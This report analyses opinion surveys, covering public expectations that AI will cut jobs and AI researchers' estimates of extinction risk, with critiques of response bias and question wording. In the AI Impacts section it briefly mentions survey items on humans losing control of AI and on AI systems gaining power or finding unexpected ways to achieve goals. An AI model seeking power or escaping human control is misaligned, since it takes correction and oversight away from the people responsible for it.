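In rich countries, a majority often expects AI to cut jobs. Southern's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026) notes that this belief is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones. Americans are the third most likely to hold it, after South Koreans and Australians. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency APN (АПН), lists more national results, including 61% for Britain and 60% for France.

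| Country | AI will lead to fewer jobs | AI will widen the gap between rich and poor |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76% | 54% |
| Australia | 76% | 52% |
| United States | 71% | 46% |
| Greece | 68% | 42% |
| Canada | 61% | 41% |

In each of these countries, at least a fifth of adults expect fewer jobs but didn't say that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. Some of them may be unsure about inequality, and others may think that AI threatens well-paid office work as much as badly paid work. Few people expect AI to narrow the gap. The share is highest in Pakistan, at 24%.

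Much of the difference between rich and poorer countries comes from people who have no view. TechSpot reports that in many middle-income countries, wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to expect job losses, largely because people with less money and schooling more often say they aren't sure. If the medians stand for a typical country, about 68% of people there with a definite view expect fewer jobs (46 out of 68), compared with 83% of Americans with a definite view. By this rough calculation, leaving out people without a definite view shrinks the difference from 25 points to 15. The remaining 15 points are real disagreement, because definite answers of "more jobs" or "not much difference" are more common in the typical country than in the United States.

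People who are unsure are not necessarily optimists. People who have heard a lot about AI are more worried about its effect on jobs, so "fewer jobs" could become a majority view in many more countries if the unsure grow more like them as they hear more. But the unsure might just as easily look at their own economies and conclude that AI matters less there. TechSpot suggests that people in rich countries expect AI to take mostly white-collar jobs, and such jobs make up a smaller share of employment in poorer countries.

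Worry about job losses follows nearly the opposite pattern. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* describes an international survey that ranks countries by net concern, the share of people who are worried minus the share who aren't. The Philippines ranked highest at +61, followed by India (+40) and Indonesia (+36). Estonia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark were all below −40. Net concern was +7 in low-income economies as a group, 0 in middle-income economies and −20 in high-income economies.

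A score of +61 means that at least 61% of Filipinos were worried. Yet when Pew asked Filipinos what they expected to happen to jobs, more were unsure than expected fewer jobs. Both results make sense if people worry about what losing a job would do to them, regardless of how likely it is. A Swede who loses her job can usually count on unemployment benefits, but many Filipinos can't, so they can fear job losses without being confident that they will happen. The Express Tribune reports that financially insecure people were more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs, which supports this reading. Polls of worry and polls of expectations can therefore rank the same countries in almost reverse order, and a headline about "fear of AI taking jobs" could be based on either.

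### Their own jobs

Far fewer American workers fear for their own jobs than expect jobs in general to disappear. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of U.S. workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. About 18% of workers told Gallup in February 2026 that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to the news site LatestLY.

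| Belief | Who answered | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | Adults | June 2026 | 71% |
| AI will cause widespread job losses within ten years (Verasight) | Adults | May 2026 | 68% |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (Saad) | Workers | Published September 2026 | 27% |
| Technology is likely to eliminate my job within five years (LatestLY) | Workers | February 2026 | 18% |

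Gallup's figures cover only workers, while Pew's also include pensioners and others without a job. This difference doesn't explain the gap between their results, because Americans under 65 are slightly more likely than the whole population to expect fewer jobs.

The answers don't contradict each other, though. If AI removes one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs will be right, and so will the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs. Total employment can also fall without any dismissals if employers don't replace people who retire.

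People would be too optimistic about themselves only if they rated their own risk, on average, below the share of jobs they expect to be lost overall. Imagine 100 workers who all believe that AI will eliminate 20 of their 100 jobs. By that estimate, their individual risks must average 20%, so if each puts his own risk at 5%, the group is too optimistic. To detect this, a pollster would have to ask the same workers for both numbers about the same period. Pew and Gallup asked different people about different periods, and neither asked for a number.

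People may still be somewhat too optimistic about their own jobs. Psychologists have long found that people tend to rate their own chance of divorce, illness or an accident as lower than other people's. The same pattern appears in questions about AI unrelated to work. Americans polled by YouGov, for example, were more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves.

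The difference in time span could account for a large part of the gap. Suppose that AI eliminates 18% of jobs in the next five years, and then 18% of the remaining jobs in each five-year period after that. After 20 years, about 55% of today's jobs would be gone (1 − 0.82⁴). This is only an illustration, because Gallup's 18% is the share of workers who think they are likely to lose their job, not a forecast of the share of jobs that will go. But it shows that workers could be fairly unworried about the next five years and still have good reason to expect heavy job losses over 20.

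But the gap remains when both questions cover the same time span. In 2015 Pew asked Americans about the next 50 years, and 65% expected robots and computers to do much of the work that humans were then doing. In the same survey, 80% of workers expected their own job to exist in its current form 50 years later. Many jobs could survive if machines did much of the work, but four out of five could hardly survive unchanged, so some of those workers must have thought their own job would be an exception.

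People may have had good reason to worry less about their own jobs than about other people's. A nurse or an electrician knows the awkward parts of her own work that a machine might not manage, but sees other jobs only from the outside. This knowledge doesn't seem to keep people calm, though, because workers who use AI a lot know both their job and the machine's limits, and they are the most anxious. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analysed four waves of Gallup data collected between 2023 and early 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year.

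Makridis concludes that using AI makes people more anxious, except where managers have well-structured practices. The link may also arise because people whose tasks AI does well have the most reason both to use it and to fear it. Even repeated surveys can't easily separate these explanations. Under either one, workers' answers about their own jobs reflect something about those jobs, so they aren't just blind optimism.

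The finding also casts doubt on everyone else's lack of worry about job loss. LatestLY reports that roughly half of American workers use AI once a year or not at all. Many of these workers told Gallup that they preferred to work without it, had ethical objections or worried about privacy, according to Sanders (2026). They may be right that AI can't do their work, but few of them have tested whether it can.

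Workers also don't decide whether their jobs survive, however well they know the work. TechSpot reports that 99% of executives surveyed by the consultancy Mercer expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. An executive who expected to cut one job in fifty could give the same answer as one who expected to cut half, so the result is less drastic than it sounds. Some employers have since rehired workers they had replaced with AI.

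None of these explanations alone accounts for the gap between 71% and 27%. The longer period and the weaker claim in Pew's question probably explain most of it. Judging by the 2015 survey, optimism probably explains some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much.

People who feel safe in a job can still doubt that they or their children could find another. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,062 American adults from 28 September to 4 October 2026, which asked how concerned they were that people who want work can't find it. The share who were very concerned was 27% when the series began in July 2022, and it rose sharply in the latest results. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may be lowering Americans' confidence even if AI isn't taking their jobs yet.

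The question was about finding work in general, so a weak job market could produce the same rise even without AI. But it does cover a danger that Gallup's questions miss, which is that companies may respond to AI by hiring less. At first, that would do little harm to people who already have jobs and would mainly hurt job seekers, many of whom are young. This would fit the steep rise in pessimism among Americans under 30, although Pew didn't ask them for their reasons.

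### Before ChatGPT

The idea that machines will leave people without work is much older than ChatGPT. Marketplace (2023) recalls a 1966 film about the mainframe computer that raised the possibility of it making "man himself obsolete". By the 2010s pollsters were regularly asking about job loss, usually in questions about robots.

The European Commission's opinion survey, Eurobarometer, found in 2012 that 70% of people in the European Union agreed that robots steal people's jobs. In 2017, when the question covered both robots and AI, 72% agreed, and 74% thought that robots and AI would eliminate more jobs than they created. In the United States that year, Pew found that 72% of adults were worried about a future in which robots and computers can do many of the jobs humans do now.

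These figures are about as high as today's. Eurobarometer's 74% is even higher than the 60% to 68% that Pew recorded in France, Britain and Greece in 2026, but the difference doesn't show that Europeans have become less worried. Eurobarometer asked people whether they agreed with a statement, while Pew let them choose between several outcomes or say they weren't sure, which would lower the figure even if nobody had changed their mind. A large majority of Europeans already expected machines to destroy jobs at least five years before ChatGPT appeared, so such a majority shouldn't be presented as a reaction to it.

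American opinion is harder to trace. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 27% expected automation and AI to create more jobs than they eliminate. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 5% expected more jobs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people who tend to agree with survey statements would have raised the 27%, and Pew offered "not much difference" and "not sure" as alternatives. The only firm evidence of a change is the seven-point rise over two years on Pew's own repeated question. Pew hadn't asked that question in any other country before 2026, so there is no comparable trend elsewhere.

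People used to be less gloomy about automation itself than the answers about robots stealing jobs suggest. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that people in an earlier international survey were divided over how AI and job automation affect society. Younger and better-educated people were often the most favourable to AI. In the 2026 survey, young adults were the group most worried about job losses in a number of countries, and educated people in many middle-income countries were more likely than others to expect them. A person can welcome AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs, so the two surveys don't prove that anyone changed their mind.

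American workers have become more worried about losing their own jobs to technology. Gallup has asked the same question since 2017, so its results can be compared across years. Until 2021, between 13% and 17% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, according to the trade publication Vision Monday. The share reached 22% in 2023 and slipped to 20% in 2025, before jumping to 27%. This worry is therefore at least one and a half times as common as it was in any year before ChatGPT, while the belief that machines destroy jobs in general was already widespread.

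Nearly all of the increase in worry between 2021 and 2023 came from workers with a college degree. The share of them who were worried rose from 8% to 20%, while the share among workers without a degree stayed at about 24%, Vision Monday reports. Workers without a degree had long been more anxious, and earlier machines had mostly threatened factory and clerical work. ChatGPT, however, could draft reports and write computer code, which many graduates do for a living.

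## Surveys that ask AI researchers how likely extinction is

The best-known figures for how likely AI researchers think extinction is come from a survey by AI Impacts, which Katja Grace has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the three rounds published so far, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, or 10% with one wording of the question. Critics have criticized almost every part of the method. Their objections to the sample mostly fail, but their doubts about what researchers mean by "5%" are harder to answer.

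### How the 2023 survey worked

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, or 92%. About 8% of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. An "AI researcher" in this survey is anyone who published at one of the six venues in 2022, from a famous professor to a student with a single paper.

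The team took two main steps to keep people with strong views from dominating the replies. It first tested payment on two random groups of about 1,000 people, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The group offered $50 replied substantially more often, so the team made everyone the same offer for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. As in 2016, the team also hid the topic. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the invitation described it only as "the future of AI progress".

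To keep the survey short, the software gave each person a random selection of questions. Nearly everyone was asked whether very advanced AI would be good or bad for humanity. Later, each person got one of three versions of the question that combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Half got the main version, and a quarter got each of the others.

### What the researchers answered

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
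|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Chance that the long-run impact of very advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

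The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question. It was a majority only on the question about losing control.

The medians don't show how widely respondents disagreed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the middle half of the answers to the main version of the question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents put the chance at 19% or higher. These high answers raise the mean to more than three times the median.

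The second row of the table is hard to reconcile with the first. Extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a mean answer 3.2 points higher, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference. Respondents may expect almost all of the danger within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

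For the question in the last row, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 52% to the two good outcomes, 21% to a roughly neutral one and 27% to the two bad ones. About 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to the worst outcome. Of those who thought a bad outcome more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to the best. One respondent in ten put the chance of the worst outcome at 25% or more.

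Researchers agreed much more about whether to prioritise safety research. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise research aimed at minimising the risks of AI, 34% said much more than now, 36% said more, and 8% said less. The survey defined this research broadly, including work on making AI systems easier to understand, so a respondent could want more of it without fearing extinction.

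Respondents were less enthusiastic when asked a narrower question, based on AI Impacts' summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". While 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. In a group of 671 respondents, 55% attributed concerns about future risks from AI almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research.

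### From 2016 to 2023

The questions have barely changed since 2016, so the results are easier to compare across years than those of most polls about AI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2022 the team contacted a random half of these researchers because it was sharing the list with another survey.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,634 | 4,271 | 20,066 |
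| Replied | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Want more safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Researchers' support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, and the median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome halved. Both changes came before ChatGPT's release. In the year after the release, concern about AI jumped among the American public, but researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction changed little. The mean answer to the main version of the question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the mean answer to the question about losing control fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

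Researchers probably didn't become less afraid between 2022 and 2023, although the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance on the good-to-bad question fell from 48% to 38%. Their answers to the other two questions stayed steady. The new venues don't explain the fall, since researchers from the original two conferences answered much like the rest in 2023. A difference in response rates might. Only 76% of respondents (559 of 738) answered the question in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were less worried than those who carried on, the 48% was too high.

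In one year, researchers' forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, but they did not think AI any more likely to end in disaster. Their forecast for when machines will be able to do every occupation was still as late as 2116.

### Who answered

About 85% of the people with working addresses didn't reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace published in October 2025 to answer critics, defends the response rate as normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had a response rate of 4%. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out non-response bias.

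A small response bias could create a false majority. On the good-to-bad question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If only half of the invited researchers held that view, and 17.3% of them replied compared with 12.7% of the others, the overall response rate would be 15% and 58% of respondents would hold the view, matching the survey's results.

The finding that many researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance is much more reliable. On the main extinction question, 47% did. If they had been twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 31%, and even if they had been three times as likely, it would be about 23%.

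Grace has a good argument that the real bias was smaller than this. The invitation gave people no obvious reason to connect the survey with extinction. They could have recognised her name or her organisation, but in 2022 the team varied the affiliations and logos in its emails and saw no systematic effect on replies. About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

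The most useful check is to look at researchers who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This group combines the two lowest answers to an AI Impacts question about how much thought people had given the subject: "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for people who had talked about it a few times. People who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. Only about 10% of respondents chose "a great deal", so even if people who work on AI safety were more likely to reply, they were too few to produce the overall median.

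The check can't detect sceptics who declined to take part, and some did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). During the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't responded. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace takes this to suggest that about 10% of non-respondents might refuse because of their opinions, though she thinks the real share is lower.

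If 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 were committed sceptics who would all have put the worst outcome below 5%, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share giving the worst outcome at least a 5% chance would drop from 58% to 53%. This fairly harsh assumption still leaves a small majority, but twelve replies are too few to show how many such sceptics there are.

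Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation and suspects that busy senior people often do. She is right that they reply less often. AI Impacts looked up samples of respondents and non-respondents and found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But the opinions of those who did were similar to other respondents', and 59% of them gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. Experience made more of a difference, as the share was 48% among respondents with 20 or more years in their current field.

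Other groups were also underrepresented, including women and people who work in industry. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, so their low response rate would have slightly lowered the overall estimate.

Mitchell also objects that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. This criticism is valid. The survey covers researchers who publish at mainstream technical venues, so it doesn't show what researchers at FAccT and AIES would have said, and some of them may see extinction as a distraction from present harms.

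Another objection is that very few people answered each question. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin objects that 162 of the 4,271 people invited in 2022 answered the question on losing control, which Sundin calls a 4% response rate. That rate counts people who never saw the question along with those who refused to answer. AI Impacts assigned the question at random, so the 162 represent all 738 respondents, with a margin of error of about eight points. Sundin disputes the figure that half of researchers saw a risk of at least 10%. Among respondents, the share could have been between 42% and 58%. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question and the share was 51%.

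Few people can have left the 2023 survey when they reached the alarming questions, since 95% finished it. Grace considers the worst case, in which the least worried 5% dropped out early and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question, and finds that the median would still be 5%. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished, but the extinction answers from the two years are so similar that drop-outs can't have mattered much.

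### Who asked

AI Impacts has ties to people who think AI may destroy humanity. Its surveys received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Scientific American describes Open Philanthropy as a promoter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly focuses on AI as a threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told the magazine that some people in AI are uncomfortable with this focus, which they say comes at the expense of other issues.

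Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of it went to the respondents, to reduce the bias that critics suspect. She also points out that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to kill everyone. These points don't prove that the organisers are neutral, but outsiders can check their work, because they registered their analysis plan for 2023 in advance and published the questions and the anonymised answers.

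Surveys by other groups are a better test of AI Impacts' results. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML about the same five outcomes, and 524 of 2,652 replied. Their median probability for the worst outcome was 2%. This survey is not fully independent, because Zhang had also worked on AI Impacts' 2016 survey. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the target population answered, so it is weaker evidence. Both results suggest that serious concern is common among researchers, but AI Impacts' 5% median for the worst outcome is less stable than its own surveys make it look.

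The organisers' interests may matter more for the choice of questions. Dietterich says that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some tell respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. That assumption is contestable, as he says, but it doesn't seem to have inflated the results. The good-to-bad question included it and had the lowest mean in the table, 9%, while the three extinction questions left it out and had means of 14% to 19%.

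### What "5%" means

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey in 2023 and later regretted it. He complains that it asked about human extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. More precise questions would have made the answers easier to interpret, because two people who both answer 5% may be imagining entirely different events. But they might not have produced lower estimates, since the question about losing control named a broad cause and got higher answers.

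AI Impacts concedes that the extinction questions also cover permanent disempowerment, and that the good-to-bad question gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Grace thinks it could be a small part, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. A headline that says researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore goes beyond the evidence.

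In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance was taking actions to gain power, which a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction relies on. So some of those who fear a catastrophe may have been imagining malicious people using AI, or people gradually losing influence.

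Some critics suspect that researchers write "5%" when they mean a tiny chance. They base this on a Forecasting Research Institute experiment in which college graduates' estimates fell to almost nothing when the question included the odds of rare events. Grace replies that someone with a tiny chance in mind would enter 0% or 1%, and that nearly half of the researchers gave 10% or more, which is unlikely to mean one in a million. She adds that people who have thought more about the subject, and so have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, give higher answers.

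Her first argument is weak, because the graduates could also have entered 0% or 1%, and their median was 2% before they saw any odds. Her other two arguments are better, though people may think a lot about the subject because they were already worried. Researchers are also more used to numbers than most graduates. The criticism remains unresolved, and AI Impacts could settle much of it by showing the odds of rare events to a random half of its next respondents.

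The most basic objection is that nobody has grounds for such a forecast. Sundin wrote in 2023 that asking AI researchers about the danger of superhuman AI was like asking the Wright brothers, at the time of their first flight, how safe a jumbo jet would be. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts didn't ask them to justify their numbers. Respondents who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. This is evidence against bias in the survey, but it also supports the critics, because it suggests that thinking about the subject has little effect on the median.

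The researchers' forecasts of dates give more cause for doubt, because they changed with the form of the question. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. When it asked other respondents for the chance by a given year, the combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years.

Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but defends them for two reasons. People used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. Governments also have to decide whether to speed AI up or regulate it, and any such decision relies on a guess about the future, even an unstated one. These are fair reasons to ask researchers the question and to use their answers as evidence of what they believe, but much weaker reasons to treat 5% as an estimate of the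 danger.

### Three years without new results

These answers are from October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and in October 2025 described the results as "coming soon", but it had not published them by early December 2026.

Recent papers still rely on the old figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% from the good-to-bad question as evidence of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the main extinction question to 241 AI models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts, so agreement with the researchers wouldn't independently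 support the researchers' estimates.

AI has advanced a great deal since then, but that alone doesn't show which way researchers' estimates of extinction have moved, because the estimates barely changed between 2022 and 2023 even though progress sped up. Surveys on a related question, how fast AI should progress, hint at a change. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. However, the two surveys asked different questions, and a researcher can want to slow down for reasons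 other than extinction, such as misuse or lost jobs.

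## Surveys that ask AI researchers what worries them

In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk, which the UCL team presents as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The survey asked a different question from the one behind AI Impacts' 5% median, so the two results don't conflict. Where the two surveys' questions overlap, the answers are similar.

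### What the researchers named

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal accepts them. They found 165,226 people who had written papers posted there in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. "AI researcher" is therefore broader here than in AI Impacts' surveys, which cover people who published at leading venues. It includes scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. About 77% of those who took part worked at universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI.

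A total of 3,718 people answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey team sorted their answers into about 50 categories.

| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
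| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

No single worry dominated the replies. Existential risk came sixteenth, behind several categories that the table leaves out, and some respondents dismissed it outright. One respondent, whose reply was categorized as malicious use, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and feared what people would do with much stupider AI. Jobs came fourth, but only about 7% of the replies mentioned them.

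Respondents' worries depended partly on what they expected AI to become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't) and less likely to worry about hype (2%, compared with 10%).

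### Researchers and the British public

The UCL team also borrowed questions that the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's official statistics agency, asked 12,511 adults in 2023. Jack Stilgoe, a member of the team, had advised on those questions. In the table, the researchers' exact figures come from Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), and the public's come from ONS (2023) and ONS (2026).

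| Answer | AI researchers, June–July 2024 | British adults, July–October 2023 | British adults, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More benefits than risks | 54% | 14% | 13% |
| Equal benefits and risks | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| More risks than benefits | 9% | 28% | 38% |
| Harm: fake news or misinformation | 77% | 68% | 81% |
| Harm: use of personal data without consent | 65% | 72% | 77% |
| Harm: cybercrime | 59% | 60% | 63% |

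Researchers and the public picked the same three harms most often, and in similar numbers, but researchers are more optimistic about the benefits. The timing of the surveys doesn't fully explain this difference, because 25% of British adults saw more risks than benefits in August 2024, a month after the UCL survey closed. The public has become much more pessimistic since then. Researchers may have too, but nobody has asked them the question again.

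O'Donovan and colleagues summarize the researchers' view by adding the first two rows, which gives 87% who think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. Adding the second and third rows is equally legitimate and gives 42% who think the risks outweigh or balance the benefits.

In the British survey, 36% of the public saw no way for AI to have a positive impact, compared with less than 1% of researchers in the UCL survey. Much of that contrast may come from the wording, because the British survey asked about "your life" and the UCL survey asked about "people's lives". A pensioner can think that AI will help schoolchildren but do nothing for her, and 57% of people aged 70 and over chose the negative answer. However, 20% of people with a degree also chose it, so researchers are probably more hopeful than other educated people.

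Another drawback of asking about the balance of risks and benefits is that someone who expects both to be enormous gives the same answer as someone who expects little of either. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) avoided this by asking 2,352 AI scientists, as well as members of the public, about risks and benefits separately. They then used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to find groups of people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the sizes of the groups.

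| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists sees both high risks and high benefits, so UCL's 9% is not the share of researchers who think AI is seriously risky. At least four in ten of the scientists in Bao's survey think it is, and most of them presumably think the benefits are worth the risks or can't decide. The questions were about AI's effects on society, so this figure doesn't measure concern about extinction.

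### How reliable the 3% is

UCL gives its response rate as 7.6%. That follows a standard definition which counts people who only started the survey.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 14% of the people contacted reached the end, so the like-for-like comparison is 14% against 5.3%.

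Grace, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, criticised the UCL survey in the AI Impacts FAQ. She objected that the response was low, that the survey didn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, that its choice of population wasn't transparent, and that it apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. The objection about transparency no longer holds, because the 2026 paper gives the paper categories, the dates and the number of authors. The objection about bias mostly still holds, because UCL sent two reminders but paid nobody, and it reports no comparison of respondents with non-respondents. UCL concedes that some self-selection is likely.

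The team says it kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. It would be odd for a fifth of people to finish a survey without agreeing to take part, so perhaps the software sent those who refused straight to the last page and recorded them as finished. If so, the team discarded no real answers, and the true completion rate was nearer 4.3%.

Non-response bias matters more for some of UCL's results than for others. A 54% majority of respondents saw more benefits than risks, but the true share would be 50% if those researchers were only about a sixth more likely to reply than the rest. The existential risk result is much less sensitive to this bias. Even if the people who worry most about existential risk were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be under 10%.

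The coding of the replies matters more. One researcher drafted the categories from a tenth of the replies, and the team then revised them and applied them to the rest. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper doesn't report how often two coders would have put the same reply in the same category. The British statisticians, by comparison, had a third analyst independently recode 10% of the replies to an open question in their own survey.

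The share of replies about existential risk depends on how the categories are divided. The paper lists "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although AI Impacts' question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment. The three categories add up to 8.4%, or 12.0% with two vaguer ones, "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "safety" (1.6%). Since one reply could fall into as many as three categories, the share of people who mentioned at least one of the five is between 4% and 12%. It is probably towards the upper end, because related categories don't seem to overlap much. Four categories about how people use AI add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of replies fell into at least one of them, according to the paper.

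Not all of those replies were about the end of humanity. One person in the alignment category worried about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, a concern that could apply to a bank's use of AI as well as to a global catastrophe. On the other hand, a researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus would probably fall under malicious use. Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse specified what kind.

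The multiple categories also mean that 3.4% isn't quite the share of researchers whose top worry is existential risk. The percentages in the full list add up to about 137%, so many people named more than one worry although the question asked for one. Some of the 3.4% may have mentioned existential risk second.

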